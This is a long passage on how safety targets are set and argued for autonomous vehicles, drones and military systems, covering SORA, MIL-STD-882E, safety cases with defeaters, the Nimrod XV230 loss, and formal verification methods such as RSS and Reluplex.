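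These objections support adding conditions to the overall target, such as no increase in pedestrian deaths and no deliberate breach of basic traffic rules. But a rule that no group may face any additional risk could block a system that saves a hundred passengers for each extra cyclist it kills, and some people would accept that trade. Limits for each group also require more evidence, because there are fewer deaths to compare within each group.

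### The cost of waiting

A demanding target can lead to more deaths if it delays a system that is already safer than human drivers. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, modelled the effects of releasing automated cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Over the long term, waiting did not save lives in any of the futures they explored, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

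The result depends on the model's assumptions that the cars are 10 percent safer on the day of release, that someone has measured this small difference correctly, and that early release helps the cars keep improving. If a company could learn almost as much from a small supervised fleet or from simulation, waiting would do less harm. An early series of crashes could also turn the public against the technology and slow its adoption.

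The number of lives saved also depends on the size of the fleet. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates that there were 36,640 road deaths in 2025. If a system 10 percent safer than the average drove every mile in the country, it would prevent about 3,700 deaths a year. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, the same system would prevent 0.22 deaths a year, or about one every four and a half years. The large numbers of lives saved in RAND's estimates come from decades of widespread use. Delaying a small first fleet by a year would therefore directly cause very few additional deaths, unless it also delayed later deployment.

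The death rate for human drivers also changes from year to year. A system 10 percent safer than the 2024 average would have had 1.07 deaths per 100 million miles, less than 3 percent better than the 2025 average. Anyone who sets a target relative to human drivers has to specify the year or commit to updating the figure.

### How regulators grade a drone flight

Drone regulators start from a fixed accident rate per flight hour. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), written by a group of national aviation authorities with help from industry, sets a target of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per ten million flight hours in mainly uncontrolled airspace and one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. JARUS chose these figures so that drones would pose no more risk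 to bystanders than crewed aviation does.

The same ground rate would be lax for robotaxis. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the fleet of 4,000 cars would drive for 6.7 million hours a year. A limit of one death per million hours would allow 6.7 deaths a year, about three times the figure for human drivers.

The current version of SORA is 2.5. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, added version 2.5 to its guidance in *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) and kept the guidance on version 2.0 in force. A June 2026 revision of EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* still describes 2.5 as the latest.

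Suppose the flood-relief drone from the hazard analysis measures 2.5 metres between blade tips and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. Its ground risk class depends on its size, its top speed and how many people live below. For this drone the class is 3 where fewer than 5 people live per square kilometre, 5 where fewer than 500 do, and 6 in a suburb with fewer than 5,000. The operator has to base the class on the most crowded part of the route, so a village with 300 people per square kilometre puts the whole flight in class 5, even if nearly all of it crosses empty fields. A parachute can lower the class by one or two points, depending on how well it works and how strong the evidence for that is.

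Air risk has four classes, from a, where crewed aircraft rarely fly, to d, where the drone is most likely to meet one. A table combines the ground and air risk classes into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, from I to VI. If the operator fits a parachute that lowers the ground risk class by one point, to 4, and flies where the air risk is class b, the flight gets SAIL III. Without the parachute it would get IV, or V over the suburb. Where the air risk is class d, it would get VI even over empty land.

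The SAIL determines how much the operator has to prove about 17 safety objectives, in matters such as design, maintenance, training and bad weather. The operator also has to show that the drone will reliably stay out of the surrounding area. That area extends 5.4 kilometres beyond the planned operation, the distance this drone covers in three minutes at top speed.

The target for deaths is the same at every SAIL, but the tolerable rate of losing control varies. One commenter in an EASA consultation wrote that about 1,000 losses of control would lead to one death at SAIL III. At the target rate, that allows one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours. Operators don't normally have to measure this rate, because JARUS defines the SAIL by the objectives they meet and the evidence they supply. It is therefore largely an assumption that operators who meet the objectives also achieve the target.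 The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* treats applications that follow the British version of the method as meeting the JARUS targets, while the regulator works with JARUS to validate the underlying assumptions.

JARUS excludes the additional hazards of carrying weapons, munitions and explosives, so a SAIL is no guide to whether an armed drone is safe.

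### How the US military grades risk

*MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon's system safety standard, grades each hazard by how severe an accident could be and how likely it is. The highest of its four severity categories, "catastrophic", includes any accident that could cause a death or a loss of at least $10 million, so one death, a hundred deaths and the loss of a $10 million drone all fall in the same category.

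Probability has five levels, plus a sixth for hazards that designers have eliminated. Training and warnings can't move a hazard to that sixth level. The standard combines severity and probability into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. It calls a risk acceptable if the appropriate authority is willing to accept it without further mitigation, so what counts as safe enough depends on who decides as well as on the risk level. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a program manager can accept low and medium risks, but serious risks need the approval of a program executive officer, and only the service's acquisition executive can accept high ones. A representative of the units that will use the system must also agree before a serious or high risk is accepted.

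Suppose a military ground robot could start moving while a mechanic is underneath it. The accident could kill, so its severity is catastrophic. If analysts expect it once in 500 robot lifetimes, the standard's example figures make it "occasional", and the risk is high. An interlock that cuts this to once in 50,000 lifetimes makes it "remote", and the risk is serious. At once in two million lifetimes it is "improbable", and the risk is medium, which the program manager can accept.

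These levels are broad. "Remote", for example, covers probabilities from one in a million to one in a thousand, which in a stock of 2,000 robots means anywhere from 0.002 to two expected accidents. Anyone deciding whether to accept a serious risk should therefore ask for the estimated number of accidents across the whole stock.

Under the standard, engineers grade software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware rather than by probability alone, because they can't estimate a program's failure rate from historical data as they can for hardware. An index from 1 to 5 then sets how much checking the software needs, with 1 requiring the most.

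| Software category | What the software can do | Index if an error could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Control dangerous hardware with no chance of a planned, safe intervention | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Control it, but leave time for an independent safeguard to intervene | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Give commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | 2 |
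| 4. Influential | Inform an operator, who need not act to prevent an accident | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither control dangerous hardware nor supply safety information | 5 |

At index 1, the program must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Index 2 does not require the code analysis, and index 3 does not require the design analysis either. If a program skips work that index 1 requires, it must record the risk as high. The manager must then decide whether to pay for the work or ask the acquisition executive to accept the risk.

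"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in the definition of an autonomous weapon. Software belongs in category 1 if it can cut a drone's motors and nothing can stop it, even if a pilot chooses the route. The index measures the amount of checking, not the chance of failure. Code analysis reveals little about a neural network, so engineers could complete every task for index 1 and still not know how often the network misclassifies an ambulance as a tank.

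The standard dates from 2012. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a new edition.

### Why weapons lack an agreed benchmark

Some parts of a weapon have a numerical safety limit, such as a one-in-a-million chance of a fuze arming too early. But there is no accepted maximum rate for attacking the wrong target. There are no public statistics on how often soldiers make that mistake per decision, comparable to those on road deaths per mile. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires them to work as anticipated in realistic conditions but doesn't set a maximum error rate.

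The safety standard doesn't settle the matter either. It defines a mishap as unintentional harm, which covers a missile fired at a misidentified ambulance. The definition fits less well when a commander attacks a valid target knowing that civilians nearby may die. In *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Hales (2023) reports that in September 2023 the Pentagon added a definition of civilian harm to the standard and listed mitigating that harm among the requirements that programs should identify. The plan behind the change included examples of useful features, such as a way to abort an attack after launch. Hales describes no limit on how much civilian harm is acceptable.

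Such a limit would be hard to set because people can also die when a weapon doesn't fire. Suppose an air-defence battery protects a base from 100 missiles, each of which would kill two soldiers if it got through, while 1,000 airliners with 150 people aboard each pass within range. On a permissive setting, the battery stops 95 missiles and shoots down one airliner in 10,000, so the expected deaths are 10 soldiers and 15 civilians. On a cautious setting, it stops 80 missiles and shoots down one airliner in 100,000, so the expected deaths are 40 soldiers and 1.5 civilians.

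The permissive setting causes fewer deaths in total, 25 against 41.5, but ten times as many civilian deaths. Adding the deaths together counts a soldier and an airline passenger equally, but the law of war distinguishes between them. DeLuca and Vega also note that failing to protect civilians can turn battlefield success into strategic failure. Friendly aircraft would complicate the choice further, because shooting one down also weakens the defence.

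The better setting also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If only 10 came, the permissive setting would lead to 16 deaths and the cautious one to 5.5. Engineers can measure how often the battery errs on each setting, but they can't know how many missiles will come or which aircraft will be nearby. The commander therefore has to choose the setting for each deployment, and needs the rates of both kinds of error to do so.

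## Arguing the case with claims, evidence and doubts

A developer with a safety target usually writes a safety case, which argues from evidence that the system meets the target. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces safety cases with an explicit argument to the 1970s. In the 1990s, engineers began to organise the argument as a tree, with one broad claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

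Many engineers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has different symbols for claims, reasoning steps, context and evidence. Another notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, covers much the same content. For a small case, a nested list works just as well.

### A truck and a closed lane

Suppose a company runs driverless trucks on motorways where road crews sometimes close a lane with cones. Part of its safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

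- Claim: The truck handles a closed lane safely.
  - Context: Named motorways, day or night, dry or wet but above freezing, at up to 25 metres per second (56 mph). "Safely" means that the truck changes lane or stops before the first cone, without making another driver brake hard.
  - Claim: The truck recognises a closed lane from at least 150 metres away.
    - Evidence: In 400 approaches on a test track, the shortest recognition distance was 170 metres.
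    - Doubt: Every cone on the track was upright, but wind and traffic knock cones over on real roads.
    - Evidence that would answer it: More approaches with fallen and missing cones, some of them at night in rain, and recordings of real closures.
  - Claim: Once the truck has recognised the closure, it changes lane or stops in time.
    - Evidence: Simulations and track runs with heavy traffic, in which the truck stopped whenever nobody let it in.
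  - Claim: Recognising the closure and then changing lane or stopping is all the truck needs to do.
    - Evidence: A hazard analysis of lane closures, which road crews have reviewed.
    - Doubt: A worker may wave traffic into the closed lane to let an ambulance through.
    - Evidence that would answer it: Tests in which the truck obeys a worker's hand signals, or in which it notices the worker and waits for a person at a distance to advise it.

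The 150 metres come from the truck's speed and brakes. If the truck takes one second to react and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, it travels 25 metres before braking and 125 metres while braking. On ice it might manage only 1 metre per second squared and need about 340 metres, so the claim would be false without "above freezing" in the context.

The company must also argue that the truck stays safe when it leaves that context, for example because the temperature drops during a trip. Hawkins and colleagues put separate claims for operation inside and outside the operating conditions near the top of their model argument.

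Safety engineers call the doubts "defeaters". *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the upright cones. An undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning. The worker's hand signals reveal one, because a truck that recognises every closure and stops in time could still block an ambulance. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false, as there would be if one of the company's trucks drove through a row of cones.

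Engineers can easily leave out the last of the three sub-claims because it sounds obvious. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to include such claims so that, wherever possible, the sub-claims in each step guarantee the claim above them. Once the claim is written down, someone has to find evidence for it, and a reviewer can challenge it.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The 400 track approaches look impressive, but a truck that fails to recognise fallen cones would probably have passed them too. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that good evidence must discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure they discuss, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, compares the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if the claim is false:

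(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a truck that recognises real closures would pass all 400 approaches with probability 0.99, and one that doesn't would pass with probability 0.90. The measure is then 0.09 / 1.89, or about 0.05. If the probabilities for a smaller test, with a few dozen approaches to fallen cones, are 0.95 and 0.10, the measure is 0.85 / 1.05, or about 0.81, so the smaller test gives stronger evidence than the 400 easier approaches.

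These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers. Their method doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before a company may rely on a claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concludes that practitioners have to set that threshold themselves, based on the risks of deployment.

### How the standards divide the work

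Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020 as a safety standard for vehicles with no human driver. The 281-page document doesn't prescribe any particular sensor, design or test. Philip Koopman, its lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're standardizing the safety case". Most of the document lists things a developer might forget, from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre tread lying on fresh asphalt. These prompts range from mandatory to recommended, and a company needs to address only those that matter for its vehicle.

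Use of UL 4600 in the United States is voluntary, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*, unless a law comes to require a safety case. A company that conforms to the standard doesn't receive a certificate and doesn't have to tell anyone.

ISO/TS 5083 is an international specification for automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) treats it as complementary to UL 4600. UL 4600 supplies the structure of claims and evidence, while ISO/TS 5083 covers the engineering that produces the evidence, including risk criteria, layers of verification and monitoring after release. ISO/TS 5083 also builds on older automotive standards that address failed parts and inadequate designs.

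The University of York's guidance, SACE, applies to autonomous systems of any kind, including drones and warehouse robots. Its reusable argument patterns cover the whole system, from the first concept to the requirements for each subsystem, and the testing of the finished product. It doesn't cover how engineers build individual components or manage safety after release, and it relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe". The July 2026 version mainly revised the verification stage. York's companion guidance, AMLAS, covers components that use machine learning, from the collection of training data onwards. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), co-written by an engineer at the British self-driving company Wayve, finds that AMLAS still relies on manual work and doesn't fully deal with systems that keep learning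 in use.

Engineers would follow ISO/TS 5083 to design and test the truck's response to closed lanes. They would use SACE to argue that they had found the dangerous situations at lane closures, and AMLAS to argue that the network's training images included enough fallen cones. A reviewer would use UL 4600 to check for anything the engineers had forgotten.

### What companies have published

Uber's self-driving division published its safety case framework in July 2019 and let anyone reuse it. Its top claim was that the vehicles were safe enough to be on public roads. Uber divided that claim into five subclaims: that the vehicles were proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora, which bought the division, published a framework in 2021 with the same five subclaims.

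Waymo has put more emphasis on how to judge a case. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo's Case Credibility Assessment checks whether the argument suits the overall aims, whether the evidence is sound and representative, and whether the company actually carries out the process. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) comes from Edge Case Research, a safety consultancy rather than a vehicle developer.

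An outsider can use these documents to compare how the companies divide the top claim into subclaims, but not how well they have supported it. The framework would look the same whether the "fail-safe" claim rested on thousands of tests or on a single design review.

### Who checks the case

UL 4600 requires the company to audit itself and to obtain an independent assessment. The assessor may be an employee, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. An employee probably knows the system better and can see more of its records, but may find it harder to delay a launch. An outside firm depends on the company for access and usually for its fee. The public sees neither assessment unless the company releases it. With weapons, secrecy also limits who can assess them.

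Assessors have had little guidance on how to grade a safety case. AVSC (2025), a best practice from an industry consortium under SAE International, addresses whether claims are credible and well supported. In *Assessing a Safety Case*, presented at SAE's congress in April 2026, Waymo engineers Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025) propose giving each claim two scores. "Procedural support" measures whether the company has specified a process, and "implementation support" measures whether it can show that it applied the process. The status of each piece of evidence gets a separate score.

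In the truck case, a written procedure for testing lane closures would provide the first kind of support, and records of the 400 approaches would provide the second. Both scores could be high even though every cone in those approaches was upright. The paper describes its method as inconclusive on its own and intended mainly for internal decisions.

At the same congress, Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, presented a three-stage method that he had applied to cases from several developers. An assessor traces the argument to cases that others have already reviewed, then grades the quality of the evidence. This makes missing claims easier to spot. But Wagner helped write one of the reference cases, an open framework, so a hazard that he and its reviewers overlooked could be missing from both the framework and the developer's case.

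### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic suppression system. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. British forces had not lost so many people in a single incident since the Falklands War of 1982.

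The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and found, in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), that leaking fuel had reached an exposed pipe at about 400 degrees. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he traces the danger to poor design and modifications from the 1960s onwards. According to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning unit in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s came to seem normal. By the early 2000s the RAF was flying its ageing Nimrods harder while the Ministry of Defence cut budgets and reorganised. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave wrote in the review that this should have been a "wake up call".

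The ministry could have found the danger through the safety case it had commissioned for the Nimrod. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's own Nimrod team carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to passages of the review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The aircrew and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. By Haddon-Cave's account, 40 percent of the risks were still open or lacked proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed XV230. The safety case also did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

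Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weak evidence against a rare fire risk, because a fleet with the defect could easily have flown for decades before a fire broke out.

The review concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. Nobody can prove this, but it is plausible, because the analysts only needed to look at a hot pipe near a fuel system and ask what would happen if the fuel leaked. They didn't need to foresee an obscure interaction between software components.

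Haddon-Cave supported safety cases, which he calls "invaluable". He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short and give maintainers and operators a major role. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from the risks instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to a 2014 presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the regulator it created in April 2010.

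### Is the method itself to blame?

Nancy Leveson, whose STPA method starts by looking for ways a system could be unsafe, sees a deeper problem in confirmation bias. It is the first of her objections that *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists alongside Haddon-Cave's. Engineers who have to argue that a truck is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may not think of testing it with fallen cones. Leveson has also suggested that a regulator reading such a case may adopt the applicant's way of thinking instead of challenging it.

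Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, disputed this in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). He asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on behalf of the US regulator don't suffer from it. The example has become less reassuring since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. A later congressional inquiry criticised the regulator for delegating too much to Boeing employees.

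One objection to safety cases is that people spend time writing about safety instead of improving it. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls this a "Paperwork Culture" and cites the Nimrod as an example. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at York, reject the idea that companies always write safety cases at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Chen and colleagues find that engineers sometimes use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to document decisions they have already made.

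A safety case gives a company more freedom than a fixed list of tests to choose its claims and evidence, so it depends more on someone trying to prove the company wrong. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Replacing safety cases with a fixed list of tests wouldn't remove the bias, because a company would still want to pass and could design its product around the list.

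### Keeping the doubts in the case

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the safety case, requires engineers to search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards. They must then show that each doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument to address it, or consciously accept any remaining doubt. Engineers can also write a "countercase", an argument that the system is unsafe. For the truck, someone trying to argue as convincingly as possible that it will hit a road worker would probably think of the fallen cones quickly.

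Doubts are useful later only if someone records them properly. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that current records are ad hoc and inconsistent. They propose a standard card with 16 criteria, including who raised the doubt, which system version it concerned, what risk remains and what should prompt engineers to review it. In one example, possible turbulence higher up casts doubt on the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. If the operator later raises the drone's altitude limit, the card shows that the earlier answer to this doubt may no longer hold.

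Engineers can also attach a measurement to a claim so that experience on the road can disprove the claim. The truck company might commit to withdrawing the recognition claim if its trucks first detect more than one in 10,000 real closures from less than 150 metres away. It would learn of the problem from late detections, before a truck hit anyone. *Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations* (Wagner and Gittleman, 2026) argues for combining such safety performance indicators with UL 4600 assessments.

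*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating part of this. Software would reopen a claim when an assumption behind it fails during operation or when confidence in the claim drops below a set level, such as 0.95. So far the team has implemented only the part that updates the argument during development, for a robot that inspects nuclear stores.

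### Whether the remedies work

There is little direct evidence that any of these methods prevents accidents. Kumar, Bagalwadi and McMurran (2026), in *Reducing Risk in Safety Critical Systems through Early Safety Case Development*, report that arguing against their own case revealed important gaps they would otherwise have missed. This is encouraging, but they are judging their own method, and an ordinary review might have found the same gaps. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two case studies and left user studies for later. Chen and colleagues build on Assurance 2.0 but still list confirmation bias and how to handle defeaters in practice among its unsolved problems.

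Researchers have also used language models to generate doubts. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) draws on 171 doubts generated for the safety cases of a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects CERN's particle collider. Reviewers scored parts of each doubt from 0 (absent or non-compliant) to 2 (specific and reasonable). Such scores can show whether a doubt is well written, but not whether it would have exposed a real danger.

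Attempts to calculate an overall confidence figure for a case have even less support. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these techniques usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. A better test would be to plant flaws in several safety cases and compare how many flaws reviewers find with and without a given technique. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities also lack proof that they are effective and worth their cost.

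The case for recording doubts therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on failures like the Nimrod's. Recording them is still probably worthwhile for a truck or a drone, because writing down a doubt takes little effort and might prevent a crash.

### Spotting a weak case

Haddon-Cave lists a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases and recommends an article by Tim Kelly of York on seven common traps. Together with the problems above, they suggest what a reviewer should look for:

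- The authors record no serious doubts, or every doubt has an answer from the person who wrote the claim.
- A claim that engineers have dealt with all hazards refers to a hazard log in which some entries are still open.
- Known defects come with excuses, along the lines of "it doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because…".
- The evidence describes the machine as designed and ignores wear.
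- A minor hazard gets as many pages as one that could kill everyone on board.
- The drivers, operators and mechanics have never seen the case, or its authors have never seen the machine.
- The diagram is several yards long, and nobody can explain the main argument without it.
- The auditor checked that the company followed its procedures but never asked whether the argument was right.
- Nobody has changed the case since release, although the software or the operating conditions have changed.

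## Proving what can be proved and monitoring the rest

A claim in a safety case is hard to dispute if a mathematical proof supports it. Engineers can prove useful properties of following distances, simple controllers and small neural networks. They can't yet prove that a car will detect every pedestrian, so they also fit components that monitor the vehicle while it runs and take over when it nears a limit.

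### What a proof covers

Abeywickrama and colleagues define formal verification as the use of mathematical methods to prove or disprove that a system meets a formal specification. To verify a system, engineers model it, state a property the model should have, and prove that no allowed input or sequence of events breaks that property. The proof covers every case in the model, including those that no one has tested.

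The flood-relief drone may release a crate only after an operator approves. A small model of its release controller could represent whether the latch is open or locked, whether the approval is absent, valid, expired or unknown, and whether the drone is over the approved point, which gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 possible states. The property to prove is that the latch opens only with a valid approval and only over the approved point.

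A program called a model checker starts from the initial state, follows every event that could happen next, and looks for a violation. If it finds one, it prints the steps that led there. For example, it might print that the operator approved a drop, the approval expired, the drone's computer restarted, and the controller reloaded the old approval as if it were new.

The result applies only to the model. If the engineers left restarts out of it, the checker would find nothing wrong, but the real drone could still drop a crate on a stale approval. Models also grow quickly. A controller with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, and each extra variable doubles that number. For complex systems, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends instead building a proof step by step with interactive software. It also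 warns that formal verification needs costly expertise and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

### A following distance with a proof

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, has proposed driving rules that engineers can prove a car obeys. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out these rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can be sure of avoiding every crash, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop others from swerving into it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee only that the car never causes a crash. Its formulas express five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

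For the car in front, the worst case is that it brakes as hard as it can while the car behind speeds up during its response time and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe distance is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

where *v* is the rear car's speed, *w* the front car's speed, ρ the rear car's response time, *a* its greatest acceleration during that time, *b* the least it will brake afterwards, and *B* the most the front car will brake. If the answer is negative, the safe distance is zero.

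Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s (56 mph), and the rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The rear car covers 12.75 metres before it brakes, by which time it is doing 26 m/s, and another 84.5 metres while braking. The front car stops in about 39 metres, so the rear car must stay about 58 metres behind. The distance is sensitive to the assumptions:

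| What changes | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 m |
| The front car is really doing 23 m/s | 64 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 66 m |
| The rear car manages only 3 m/s² on a wet road | 86 m |
| The front car could stop dead | 97 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 99 m |

The proof that a car following this rule never hits the one in front works by induction. The car starts to drive only when the distance is safe, and it can't hit the front car while the distance stays safe. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car must respond within ρ and then brake at *b* or more until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees that it doesn't hit the front car in the meantime. Each stretch of driving therefore passes without a crash, and so does the whole trip. The method still works in heavy traffic, because the car can do the calculation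 separately for each nearby vehicle and obey the strictest limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification case study of RSS, states the rule as a theorem and has a separate one for cars driving towards each other.

The proof depends on how other drivers behave, and the guarantee fails if the car in front brakes harder than *B*. Engineers could choose a huge value for *B*, but then the car would have to leave enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead stopped almost instantly, and other drivers would keep filling the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since they determine what behaviour a driver may reasonably expect from others. If someone cuts in 20 metres ahead, under RSS that driver is at fault and the robotic car must brake, but the two may still collide.

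The proof also assumes that the car has detected the vehicle ahead and measured its distance and speed correctly. The paper treats sensing separately and claims that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could support a target of one fatality per billion hours, given redundant sensors. The arithmetic can work if the sensors fail independently, because two systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours would then fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But fog or low sun can defeat both at once, which makes joint failures far more frequent.

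### Proofs about a small neural network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which worried people who had to fit it into certified aircraft electronics. They then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

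Earlier checks of the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks accept any value within a range, and a bad answer could lie between two tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote a solver that covers the whole range. They gave it ten properties and had it look for inputs that would break them. The results included these:

| Property | Networks | Result |
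|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft is distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays under a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| The other aircraft is directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| It is close and approaching from the left: advise "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
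| Vertical separation is large: never advise a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Vertical separation is large after "weak left": advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may go on advising a turn when the other aircraft is far away. Verification had exposed a poor requirement. The last failure was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also shown it, and retraining was meant to correct it. None of these results proves that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move.

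Each network has 300 internal nodes called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If it were known in advance which of the two each node would do, the rest would be ordinary linear algebra. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues' solver therefore guesses only when it has to, often for only about a tenth of the nodes. Even so, checking the first property in the table took more than four days of computing across the 45 networks.

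Newer tools mostly use bound propagation. They start with the range of each input and calculate the range that each later node can reach. Take a tiny network that receives a car's offset from the lane centre, *x*, between −1 and 1 metre, and returns the size of the offset. One node computes ReLU(*x*), another computes ReLU(−*x*), and the output is their sum. Each node can range from 0 to 1, so adding the two maximums bounds the output at 2. That bound is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, because it ignores that the two nodes can't both be positive. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is zero or positive, the second node is 0, and if *x* is negative, the first node is 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property.

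### How far the tools reach

Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). In 2026 there were 13 tools, and the best again combined bound propagation on graphics processors with repeated splitting, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The organisers allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, although some of these problems had originally taken days.

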